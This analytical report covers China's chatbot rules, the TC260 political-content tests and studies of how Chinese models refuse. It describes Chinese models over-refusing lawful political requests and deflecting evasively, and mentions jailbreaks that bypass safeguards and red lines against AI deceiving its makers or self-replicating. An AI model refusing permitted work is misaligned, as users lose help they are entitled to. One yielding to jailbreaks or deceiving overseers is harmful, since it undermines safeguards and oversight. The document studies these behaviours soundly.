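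The draft already contained the words "to the public", which The China Project also considers an important addition. The draft's Chinese wording left some doubt about whether it covered research by itself, and Huang and colleagues translated it as though it did. The July text added an express exemption for companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This exempts a hospital's internal diagnostic model, and even a laboratory's most powerful model if the laboratory doesn't offer it to that public.

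Some of the other concessions made little difference. A company like Baidu, China's largest search engine, could easily have paid the 100,000 yuan fine that was dropped. Removing the real-name clause also changed little, because the deep synthesis provisions already required companies to verify their users. The clause on foreign services made the final text stricter than the draft.

### Core socialist values and banned content

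Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to uphold the core socialist values. The Party lists twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The list gives developers little guidance on particular answers, since the Party decides what "democracy" and "freedom" mean. The draft had required all generated content to "reflect" the values, which, read literally, would have included non-political content such as recipes.

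The list of banned content is more concrete. The Interim Measures forbid:

- calls to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system;
- whatever endangers the country's security or interests, or damages its image;
- incitement to separatism, and anything that weakens national unity or social stability;
- advocacy of terrorism or extremism;
- ethnic hatred and discrimination;
- violent or obscene material;
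- false and harmful information;
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

The final rules added national security, the nation's image and social stability to the draft's list, but the CAC removed a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order". That ban would have easily covered ChatYuan's gloomy answer about the economy. Even so, an official could still say that such an answer harmed the nation's image, or cite the deep synthesis provisions, which forbid disturbing the economic order. The removal therefore probably gave cautious companies no reason to relax their filters.

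The rest of Article 4 deals with more ordinary harms. Companies must take steps to prevent discrimination, for example by race, sex, age or health, and must respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation.

A chatbot's answers have no human author, so Article 9 makes the provider responsible for them as the producer of online information content. The provider cannot argue, as a search engine can, that it merely pointed to somebody else's page. The draft had the same rule in slightly different words.

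### How a company files a model

A company must first determine whether its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The 2018 definition is so broad that a chatbot open to the public almost certainly does. If the service qualifies, a company that offers its own model must file with the national CAC, while one whose app simply calls a model that another company has already filed only has to register with the local cyberspace office.

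To file a model, a company carries out a security assessment, which includes testing how the model answers political questions, and applies through its local CAC office. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that specialised CAC teams have also audited models themselves, focusing strongly on how often a model responds appropriately to politically sensitive queries. The regulators had to learn on the job. According to Sheehan, company representatives at early meetings about algorithm filings had to explain their systems with metaphors and simplified language.

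Once the CAC completes the filing, it publishes the details. The company must then show the model's name and its filing number in a prominent place or on the product's information page.

The draft had explicitly required the assessment before launch. The Interim Measures omit this requirement and refer to the older filing rules, which let companies file after launch. In practice, companies wait for approval. Baidu had offered its chatbot, Ernie Bot, by invitation only since March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the Measures took effect. When journalists from the news agency AFP tried it, the chatbot gave state-approved answers on taboo subjects and refused some questions, Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. In February 2026, Beijing officials presented an average filing time of two months as an improvement, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration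 of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The number of filings has grown every year. Singer and Sheehan give 64 for 2023 and 238 for 2024. Another 446 followed in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, with a further 955 apps and functions registered locally, according to the latest official figures, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), dated 20 November.

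Singer and Sheehan see the faster approvals as a sign that the authorities have grown confident that they can control what models write. That is plausible, but more applications and more experienced officials would also increase the pace of approvals. The CAC's totals include only services that completed the process, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

### Who pushed for a softer text

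MERICS, a think tank specialising in China, ranks the Interim Measures among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history. *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, describes a conflict between the regulator's own priorities and China's race with the United States. US export controls of October 2022 had restricted China's access to the advanced chips needed to train large models, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind.

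Scholars objected openly, holding roundtables and publishing articles that proposed changes to particular clauses. Chinese AI experts called for major revisions to the guarantees about training data. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan later published an analysis whose title calls failing to develop the greatest threat to security. The argument was well suited to the CAC because it turned security, the regulator's own chief concern, into a reason for leniency. Singer and Sheehan report that the big technology firms, Baidu in particular, lobbied quietly for similar changes.

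The CAC issued the draft alone, but economic ministries joined it for the final version. Zhuang signed that version with the heads of six other bodies, in this order: the economic planning agency (NDRC), the education ministry, the science ministry, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The China Project takes the high position of the NDRC and the science ministry as evidence of an emphasis on innovation. Several articles added to the final version fit that reading, with promises of shared computing power and public training data.

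Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to economic weakness as well as technological rivalry. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The June figure probably came too late to have much influence, because a CAC meeting had approved the Measures on 23 May, only six weeks after the draft appeared. The other ministries may have changed the text later, but the record doesn't show which ministry asked for which clause.

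The pressure led the CAC to drop the impossible guarantees, the retraining deadline and the burden on research and business software. The rules on political content changed far less. The CAC kept the duty to uphold the Party's values, the provider's liability for every answer and nearly all the bans, and it added new bans. There may never have been a public debate over whether content control should give way to growth. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy debate allows very little room on highly sensitive political subjects, and the known proposals were mostly about what was technically and commercially feasible. A scholar could hardly propose that models be free to discuss Tiananmen, though one could tell the CAC that no model is always truthful.

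Singer and Sheehan suggest another possible reason for the easing, which is that officials decided chatbots were less dangerous than they had first seemed. A chatbot answers one person at a time, while a viral post reaches millions. This is plausible, but a chatbot's answers can also spread, and ChatYuan's became known because people shared screenshots of them.

### Dangerous capabilities, and the Measures in 2026

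The Interim Measures contain no clause on loss of control or on dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Zou and Zhang, who teach law and journalism, say the Measures are meant to reduce the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks from information content. Article 13 calls for "safe, stable, and sustained" services, but its stated aim is to ensure normal use, so it concerns breakdowns in service.

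The Measures ban content that advocates terrorism, which would not cover a model's neutral explanation of how to make a nerve agent. The provider might well be punished under other laws, but the Measures don't require anyone to test a model for such knowledge. The draft required companies to cut off users for several kinds of misuse, including writing malicious software. The final text mentions only "illegal activities".

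The exemption for research is the larger gap for someone worried about AI escaping human control, because a laboratory can use a model internally without filing anything. The CAC wanted to ease the burden on developers and probably didn't weigh this risk. Articles 3 and 16 do provide for regulation by type and grade, which would allow ministries to write stricter rules for riskier systems.

More than three years later, the Measures are still in force and still called interim. The CAC cited them as the basis for filing in its November 2026 notice. Newer rules on labels and AI companions apply alongside them, and the filing system now covers new kinds of product. The 133 services filed in September and October 2026 included three that run on the phone and one designed to interact like a human. Foreign companies have to file too. By 9 November, Apple had completed the filing to extend Apple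 Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

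## 2024 to 2026: how models are tested for political content

The duty to uphold core socialist values does not specify anything an engineer can measure. The cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set measurable requirements on 29 February 2024 in a technical document numbered TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). Companies follow it when they prepare the security assessment for filing a model. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

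The standard is formally voluntary (the "T" in GB/T marks it as recommended), but one of its stated purposes is to support filing. Some of the companies that file models helped write the test. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both texts, alongside a research institute of the police ministry, and DeepSeek joined them for the second. Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who had said that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security, was a main drafter of both.

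### A list of 31 risks

Both texts turn the values into a list of things that an answer must not contain. The list has 31 risks in five groups, in the same order in 2024 and 2025. Companies must collect a minimum number of banned keywords and test questions for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
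| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | No minimum | 20 | No minimum |

The first group repeats the bans in the 2023 Interim Measures almost word for word, from subversion of state power to false and harmful information. It also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, so it is not purely political. An answer passes if it contains none of this content, whether or not it expresses values such as harmony or friendship.

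The other groups cover harms that European or American regulators would recognise, such as sexism, stolen trade secrets and breaches of privacy. Factual error appears only in the last group, which covers services such as medical information and psychological counselling. For other chatbots, companies must take technical steps to improve accuracy, but harmless factual mistakes don't count against the model in the test.

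The keyword minimums are better evidence than the order, which alone would be weak evidence, of what the drafters cared about most. This is because the minimums determine how much work a company puts into each risk, and each risk in the first group needs twice as many keywords as each kind of discrimination.

CSET translates *anquan* as "safety" in most of the text, reasoning that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. TC260 uses "security" in its own English title. For the first few risks on the list, the word's meaning is closer to political security than to either of these.

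### Screening the training data

Before collecting any text, a company must sample each source, which can be a single website, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content with any of the first 29 risks. Suppose a company samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper's website and finds 60 that break the rules. It may not use the site at all. If it finds 40, it may collect the articles, but it must then sample them again and filter out those that break the rules.

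Companies filter with keywords, classification models (software trained to sort text into categories) and manual review. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. Companies also use keywords to check what users type.

Companies may use foreign material if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic material, but neither text gives a ratio. The 2024 document also banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. A strict reading of this ban might have excluded Wikipedia, which Chinese developers use to keep their models competitive (Woo, 2025, *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, Wall Street Journal). The 2025 standard drops the ban but keeps the 5% limit and the filtering.

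### Testing one imagined model

A company needs three banks of test questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and tests whether the model's answers avoid them. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company must update the first two banks at least once a month.

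Suppose a company wants to file a text-only chatbot trained on 10 million documents. Under the assessment method in the 2025 standard, with the smallest permitted samples, the results would have to look like this:

| What the company checks | Sample | Pass rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents, by hand | 4,000 | At least 96% clean | 160 |
| Training documents, by software | 1,000,000 (10% of the total) | At least 98% clean | 20,000 |
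| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 100 |
| Answers to test questions, by software | 1,000 | At least 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions not to refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

The model therefore has to refuse at least 285 questions from one bank and answer at least 285 from the other.

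These rates are averages, so a model can do badly on one subject. If a refusal bank of 500 questions contained only the minimum of 20 on subversion, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. A model could answer all 12 instead of refusing and still pass, as long as it made no more than three other mistakes. A company would not want to rely on this, because officials also run their own tests.

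The 90% rule applies to "model-generated content", which both texts define as the model's direct output, before any further processing. A company therefore shouldn't be able to pass by filtering out unacceptable answers before they reach the user. It has to change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of approved answers).

The regulator seems to ask for much more than the written minimum. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of this second set concerned political ideology and criticism of the Party, according to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Another press report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, says many of the questions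 in the CAC's own audits concern Xi and politically sensitive topics. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the audit team worked in the company's conference room.

### What changed in 2025

The standard kept nearly all the numbers but gave some of them a different status.

| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 risks | Formal part of the requirements | Appendix "for reference", though the 90% rule in the main text relies on it |
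| Pass rates for refusals | In the main text | In an appendix "for reference" |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images |
| Coverage of the question banks | No rule on languages or media | Every language and medium that the service offers |
| Users who keep entering banned material | Action, such as suspension, after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets and announces its own limit |
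| Models from another company | Only if that company has filed the model | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in a model | No specific check | Regular inspections |
| Models running on a phone or other device | No separate rules | Keyword checks on the device, with updates when it is online |

Moving the refusal rates to an appendix probably changes little in practice, though it makes them look less binding. The main text still requires models to refuse extreme questions and answer the rest, and only the appendix explains how to measure this. The rule on languages could matter more, because a company can no longer test its model only in Chinese if the service also works in English.

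Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly, so CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter parts, such as the more detailed advice on keeping personal information and copyrighted work out of training data.

### Why refusing too much also fails

A refusal contains none of the 31 risks, so without the third question bank, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused every question, or at least every question about China. The public would have no use for a chatbot that refused everything, and the government wants AI to spread through the economy.

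The drafters probably had a political reason too. Most of the subjects that the third bank must cover are about China, including its system, image and history. The Party has an official account of these subjects and wants people to hear it. A student who asks about a revolutionary martyr and gets no answer may look for one elsewhere. Neither text gives this reason, but it would explain why the drafters chose these subjects instead of politically neutral ones.

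Neither text defines a refusal. A vague reply that praises government policy contains none of the listed risks and might not count as a refusal, so it could pass both tests. This gives companies a reason to train models to be evasive on sensitive subjects.

### Deception, self-replication and weapons

TC260-003 contains one sentence on the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. It tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also tells them to focus on the danger that someone will use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

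The sentence about these dangers has no accompanying test. The dangers are not among the 31 risks, and no question bank has to cover them. The sentence is in chapter 4, but the safety assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could file a model without producing any evidence about these dangers.

The 2025 standard, which companies use to file their models, sets precise pass rates for political content but drops the earlier sentence that mentioned loss of control as something to watch. It contains nothing on deception, self-replication or weapons, and its new backdoor checks cover attackers who tamper with a model, not models that act on their own. The drafters may have left extreme risks out because TC260 had already covered them in its non-binding Framework. They may also have wanted to keep only requirements that a company could test.

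### Refusals and false answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media.

When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones. BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was smaller for completely inaccurate answers, at 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the others. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about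 a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of TC260-003, because DeepSeek was the only one of the four Chinese models released after it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only a few details at a time. A request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, two American cities or two invented towns. The user might want to express an opinion or to organise other people, and might support or oppose the government.

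The four Chinese models refused 86% of the English-language requests about China, 24% of the same requests about a foreign country and 29% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and directed the user to official channels.

Requests to organise people met more resistance than requests to express a view:

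| Request to the Chinese models | Express an opinion | Organise other people |
|---|---|---|
| In support of the government | 24% refused | 54% refused |
| Against the government | 42% refused | 66% refused |

The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits the official concern with "social mobilisation capacity" and matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models also refused 42% of requests that merely expressed opposition, more than that research would suggest. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of such criticism as non-mobilising. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests. Companies have good reason to make their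 models overcautious, since they risk punishment for forbidden answers.

American models also refused 23% of the requests about China but none of those about a foreign country, so Chinese regulation can't fully explain these refusals. When the researchers compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, the extra caution of Chinese models on politics was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they excluded the two most permissive American models. The experiments that change one detail at a time are therefore better evidence than overall refusal rates.

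The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about other countries was 42 percentage points smaller in Chinese than in English. One reason is that the models often deflected in Chinese instead of refusing. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Such replies could pass a test that limits refusals, though Liu and colleagues didn't study whether companies had trained their models to deflect for this purpose.

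### The American evaluations

The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The test used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

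The absolute rates were low. One of the models, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI is also not neutral. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

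In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set, so these figures are not comparable with those from September. CAISI's reports on two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), include no measure of political alignment.

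The same evaluations also tested whether models would help with dangerous requests. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was also the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. GLM-5.2 was harder to jailbreak than earlier Chinese models, but it still answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did. Chinese companies may have prepared mainly for the political test, or they may simply be worse at making any safeguard resist jailbreaks. The second explanation would fit the findings of Liu and colleagues, who used jailbreaks to get Chinese models to comply with about three quarters of the political requests that the models had first refused in English.

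### Training data, tuning or filters

A Chinese model may fail to answer a question for several reasons. Its training data may contain little on the subject. Its developer may have tuned it to refuse or to give the official line. Or a filter in the company's app may block the answer the model produces.

Filters are the easiest to isolate because researchers can run an open-weight model without the company's app. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines and still found Party narratives, so the narratives came from the models themselves. The R1dacted study reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek-R1, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. But Woo reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. A company can tune its model and also add a filter, so both findings can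 be true.

Filters might also explain why tests disagree about whether the language of a prompt matters. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost identical evasions in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. The DeepSeek model that CAISI ran locally, however, followed the Party line much more in Chinese. A filter that works in every language would produce this difference, but so could the choice of chatbots and questions.

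The effects of training data are much harder to separate from those of tuning. Decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese internet, and a model trained on it may know little about a banned protest. Pan and Xu argue that if these gaps were the main cause, the models should behave very differently in English. The models refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The latter difference also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that general weakness in the Chinese models isn't the cause.

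Some of the behaviour looks like the result of tuning. Kimi was evidently able to explain how to organise a petition, since it did so for Canada. DeepSeek's answers also changed within months. The original R1 of January 2025 often tried to answer political questions in some depth, while the updated R1-0528 tended to reply with official slogans, according to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). Further tuning is the simpler explanation for this change, though new training data could have had the same effect.

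A model's refusal to answer isn't always censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, notes that its refusals include some answers in which the model said it didn't know the person. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, which Chinese censorship would not obviously explain.

Pan and Xu, like Liu and colleagues, mostly tested models through the developers' own services, so the refusal rates in both studies can combine all these causes. Neither study can show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused much less than the later Chinese models, but it also came from an academic setting, where the priorities may have been different. To identify the cause, researchers would need records of which text the companies removed from the training data and which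 answers they rewarded.

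## 2023 to 2024: loss of control enters official documents

On 30 May 2023, while the CAC was revising its chatbot rules, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party's top security body. It was the commission's first meeting since the Party congress the previous autumn. The commission wanted officials to protect political security and improve the "security governance" of AI and internet data, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023). The official summary mentions AI nowhere else.

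The commission named AI together with political security and internet data, which suggests it saw AI much as the CAC did, as a technology that affects what people read and believe. It also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios", but that instruction covered national security as a whole. The two documents it adopted dealt with early warning of security risks and with public communication, and neither title mentions AI.

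On the day of Xi's meeting, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (Associated Press, 2023) reported the two events together. The meeting was almost certainly not a response to the statement, since Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington and the commission must have drafted its two documents earlier. ChatGPT, then six months old, more likely prompted both. The article also quotes a Beijing newspaper's account of the meeting, which repeats Xi's 2018 formula about safe, reliable and controllable AI almost word for word.

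### The UN, the Global Initiative and Bletchley

Diplomats were more explicit. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023 (Reuters, *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*), the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for rules to stop AI from "turning into a runaway wild horse", a common Chinese image for something nobody can control. He wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could still "press the stop button at critical moments" (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*).

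This is much closer to the strict sense of loss of control than anything Xi had said in public by then. Still, control was only one of Zhang's five principles, alongside ethics, fair access for developing countries, open cooperation and peaceful use. He spent part of the speech attacking "a certain developed country" for obstructing other countries' technology. He singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as the threat to peace, and told leading companies to avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences. Eight days before the speech, the CAC and six other bodies had exempted research and internal use from China's chatbot rules.

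Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a summit for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text, the ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asks AI developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is one clause in a sentence about explainable systems and accurate data, in a paragraph about testing AI according to its level of risk.

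Far more of the Initiative is about relations between states. China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' social systems, which extends its concern with political security to international affairs. It also opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a complaint about US chip controls. Countries that wanted cheap access to AI had good reason to support the Initiative whether or not they worried about losing control of AI. Zhang sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October.

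A week later, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England for the first global summit on AI safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what people actually want. The declaration therefore names a technical cause of losing control, which neither Zhang nor the Initiative had done. It adds that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

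China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. RTHK reported his speech under the headline *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Wu also attended the second day's closed meetings of government leaders, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time. A British government statement on the UK Parliament's website includes loss of control among the dangers that participants found particularly pressing, but does not give each delegation's view.

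By signing, China showed it was willing to endorse this language, though Britain had organised the summit and the declaration imposed no duties. Wu's ministry was also losing influence over AI policy at home. When he wrote for a Chinese audience, he said human-computer collaboration would bring a new industrial revolution, according to Arcesati and Creemers in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. He may well have believed in both the danger and the opportunity, and emphasised the one that suited each audience.

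### What the scientists argued

Chinese scientists had discussed the danger for years. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warned in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* that AI with general human-level abilities could pose major risks to humanity. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that nobody can control. They proposed judging a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour, and strictly limiting its basic values. Gao Wen, a co-author, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, but that was almost three years before the paper, and the public summary of the session contains no similar warning.

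Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the most outspoken. He signed both the Center for AI Safety's statement and an earlier open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 5 June 2023 the centre he directs, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, defended both in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*. The paper argued that controlling the risks would make AI's development steadier instead of holding it back. Party officials could easily accept this argument, because they regularly speak of balancing development and security.

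Zeng spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Zhang Jun. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Zeng told the council AI might cause human extinction, and that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them. The memo is by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it collects encouraging statements, so it is a poor guide to how typical they were. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but never mentioned extinction, and ambassadors usually bring a prepared text. The meeting shows that Zeng could address diplomats, but not that he influenced what Zhang said.

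Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had a different kind of authority as a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In May 2024 he and his Tsinghua colleagues Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin published a paper in the journal Science with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. The paper warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) introduced a full Chinese translation.

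Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, about three weeks after the paper appeared and a month before the Party's Third Plenum. The published letter praised Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China and encouraged him to train more talent, but did not mention the dangers of AI. Some foreign commentators still took it as a sign that the leadership was listening to scientists who feared catastrophe. The letter shows that Xi respected Yao. Xi may also have listened to his advice, but the letter is not evidence of that.

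Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy, was the expert best placed to influence official documents. He chaired the expert committee under the science ministry that wrote the ethics principles of 2019 and the norms of 2021. The 2021 norms say that AI should be "always under human control", and the Chinese version of the Initiative that Xi announced two years later uses the same words. This is the best evidence that experts influenced official language on the subject. The phrase predates ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so the Western warnings of that year cannot have been its source. In the norms, however, it referred to a person's right to switch off an ordinary AI service, and the Foreign Ministry may have borrowed it without meaning anything more alarming.

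### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Bengio and other senior scientists also met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences for Chinese and Western researchers. Xue and Zeng took part too. The first conference took place in England in October 2023. The second was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with help from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The participants there agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers.

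Several of these dangers also appear in official Chinese documents from 2024, but the dates don't support crediting the Dialogues for the earliest one. TC260 published its sentence about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself on 29 February, ten days before the Beijing meeting began. The scientists could have passed on the ideas after their October meeting, but by then the ideas were common in English-language research, and TC260's drafters could have read about them there.

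Zeng and Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar who helped draft the TC260 document, both joined a UN advisory body on AI in October 2023, so they would have had many opportunities to discuss these risks. No public record shows whether they did, or who proposed the sentence. Academics and think tanks had contributed many provisions to China's earlier AI rules, so a scientist could plausibly have suggested this one.

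Experts who worried about catastrophe also competed with many other advisers. In April 2024 Arcesati and Creemers examined four recent Chinese texts on AI, including a white paper from a think tank under the industry ministry and an article by two scholars on ChatGPT and national security. Creemers concluded that risk management was a first priority, particularly where AI threatened "regime integrity" through undesirable content or in other ways. The two scholars worried about public opinion, leaked data, crime, mass unemployment and American dominance. Four texts are a small sample, but they suggest that a Chinese official who asked for advice about AI risk in early 2024 would probably have heard about several of these problems before loss of control.

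### One sentence in the Third Plenum decision

On 18 July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a decision on reform at its Third Plenum, the meeting in each five-year term that often sets economic policy. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes the decision as 50 pages long, with some 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029. Two of the measures concern AI governance. Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) lists them one after the other, but they are in different chapters of the decision itself.

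The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) places its instruction to improve the "development and management" of generative AI in the chapter on culture, next to measures on online news and public opinion. Its instruction to establish an "AI safety oversight system" (人工智能安全监管制度) is in chapter XIII, on national security, in an article about public safety that also covers disaster relief, industrial accidents, food and medicine, and biosecurity. AI comes last in that article, in a sentence that begins with cybersecurity.

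The Party already had a place for chatbots that say the wrong thing, but it made the second instruction a separate task, alongside accidents and epidemics. This suggests that the drafters saw AI as a possible cause of physical harm or a public emergency, as well as a source of bad content. It doesn't show that they were thinking of AI escaping control, because a self-driving bus hitting a crowd or a cyberattack on a power station would fit the article just as well.

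The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Bloomberg translated the decision's phrase as a "security supervision system", while the China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) used "safety". The surrounding topics of food and industrial accidents suggest "safety", but the same sentence also mentions cybersecurity, which suggests "security". The decision doesn't make clear which is meant, because it doesn't name a particular danger, responsible agency or method of oversight.

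The Party publishes study materials to tell its members how to understand such decisions. One of them, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, comes from Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press, which belong to the Party's propaganda and personnel departments. The answer to Question 97, on why China needs the oversight system, gives three reasons: AI is developing fast, growth needs to be high-quality, and China wants to help lead global AI governance.

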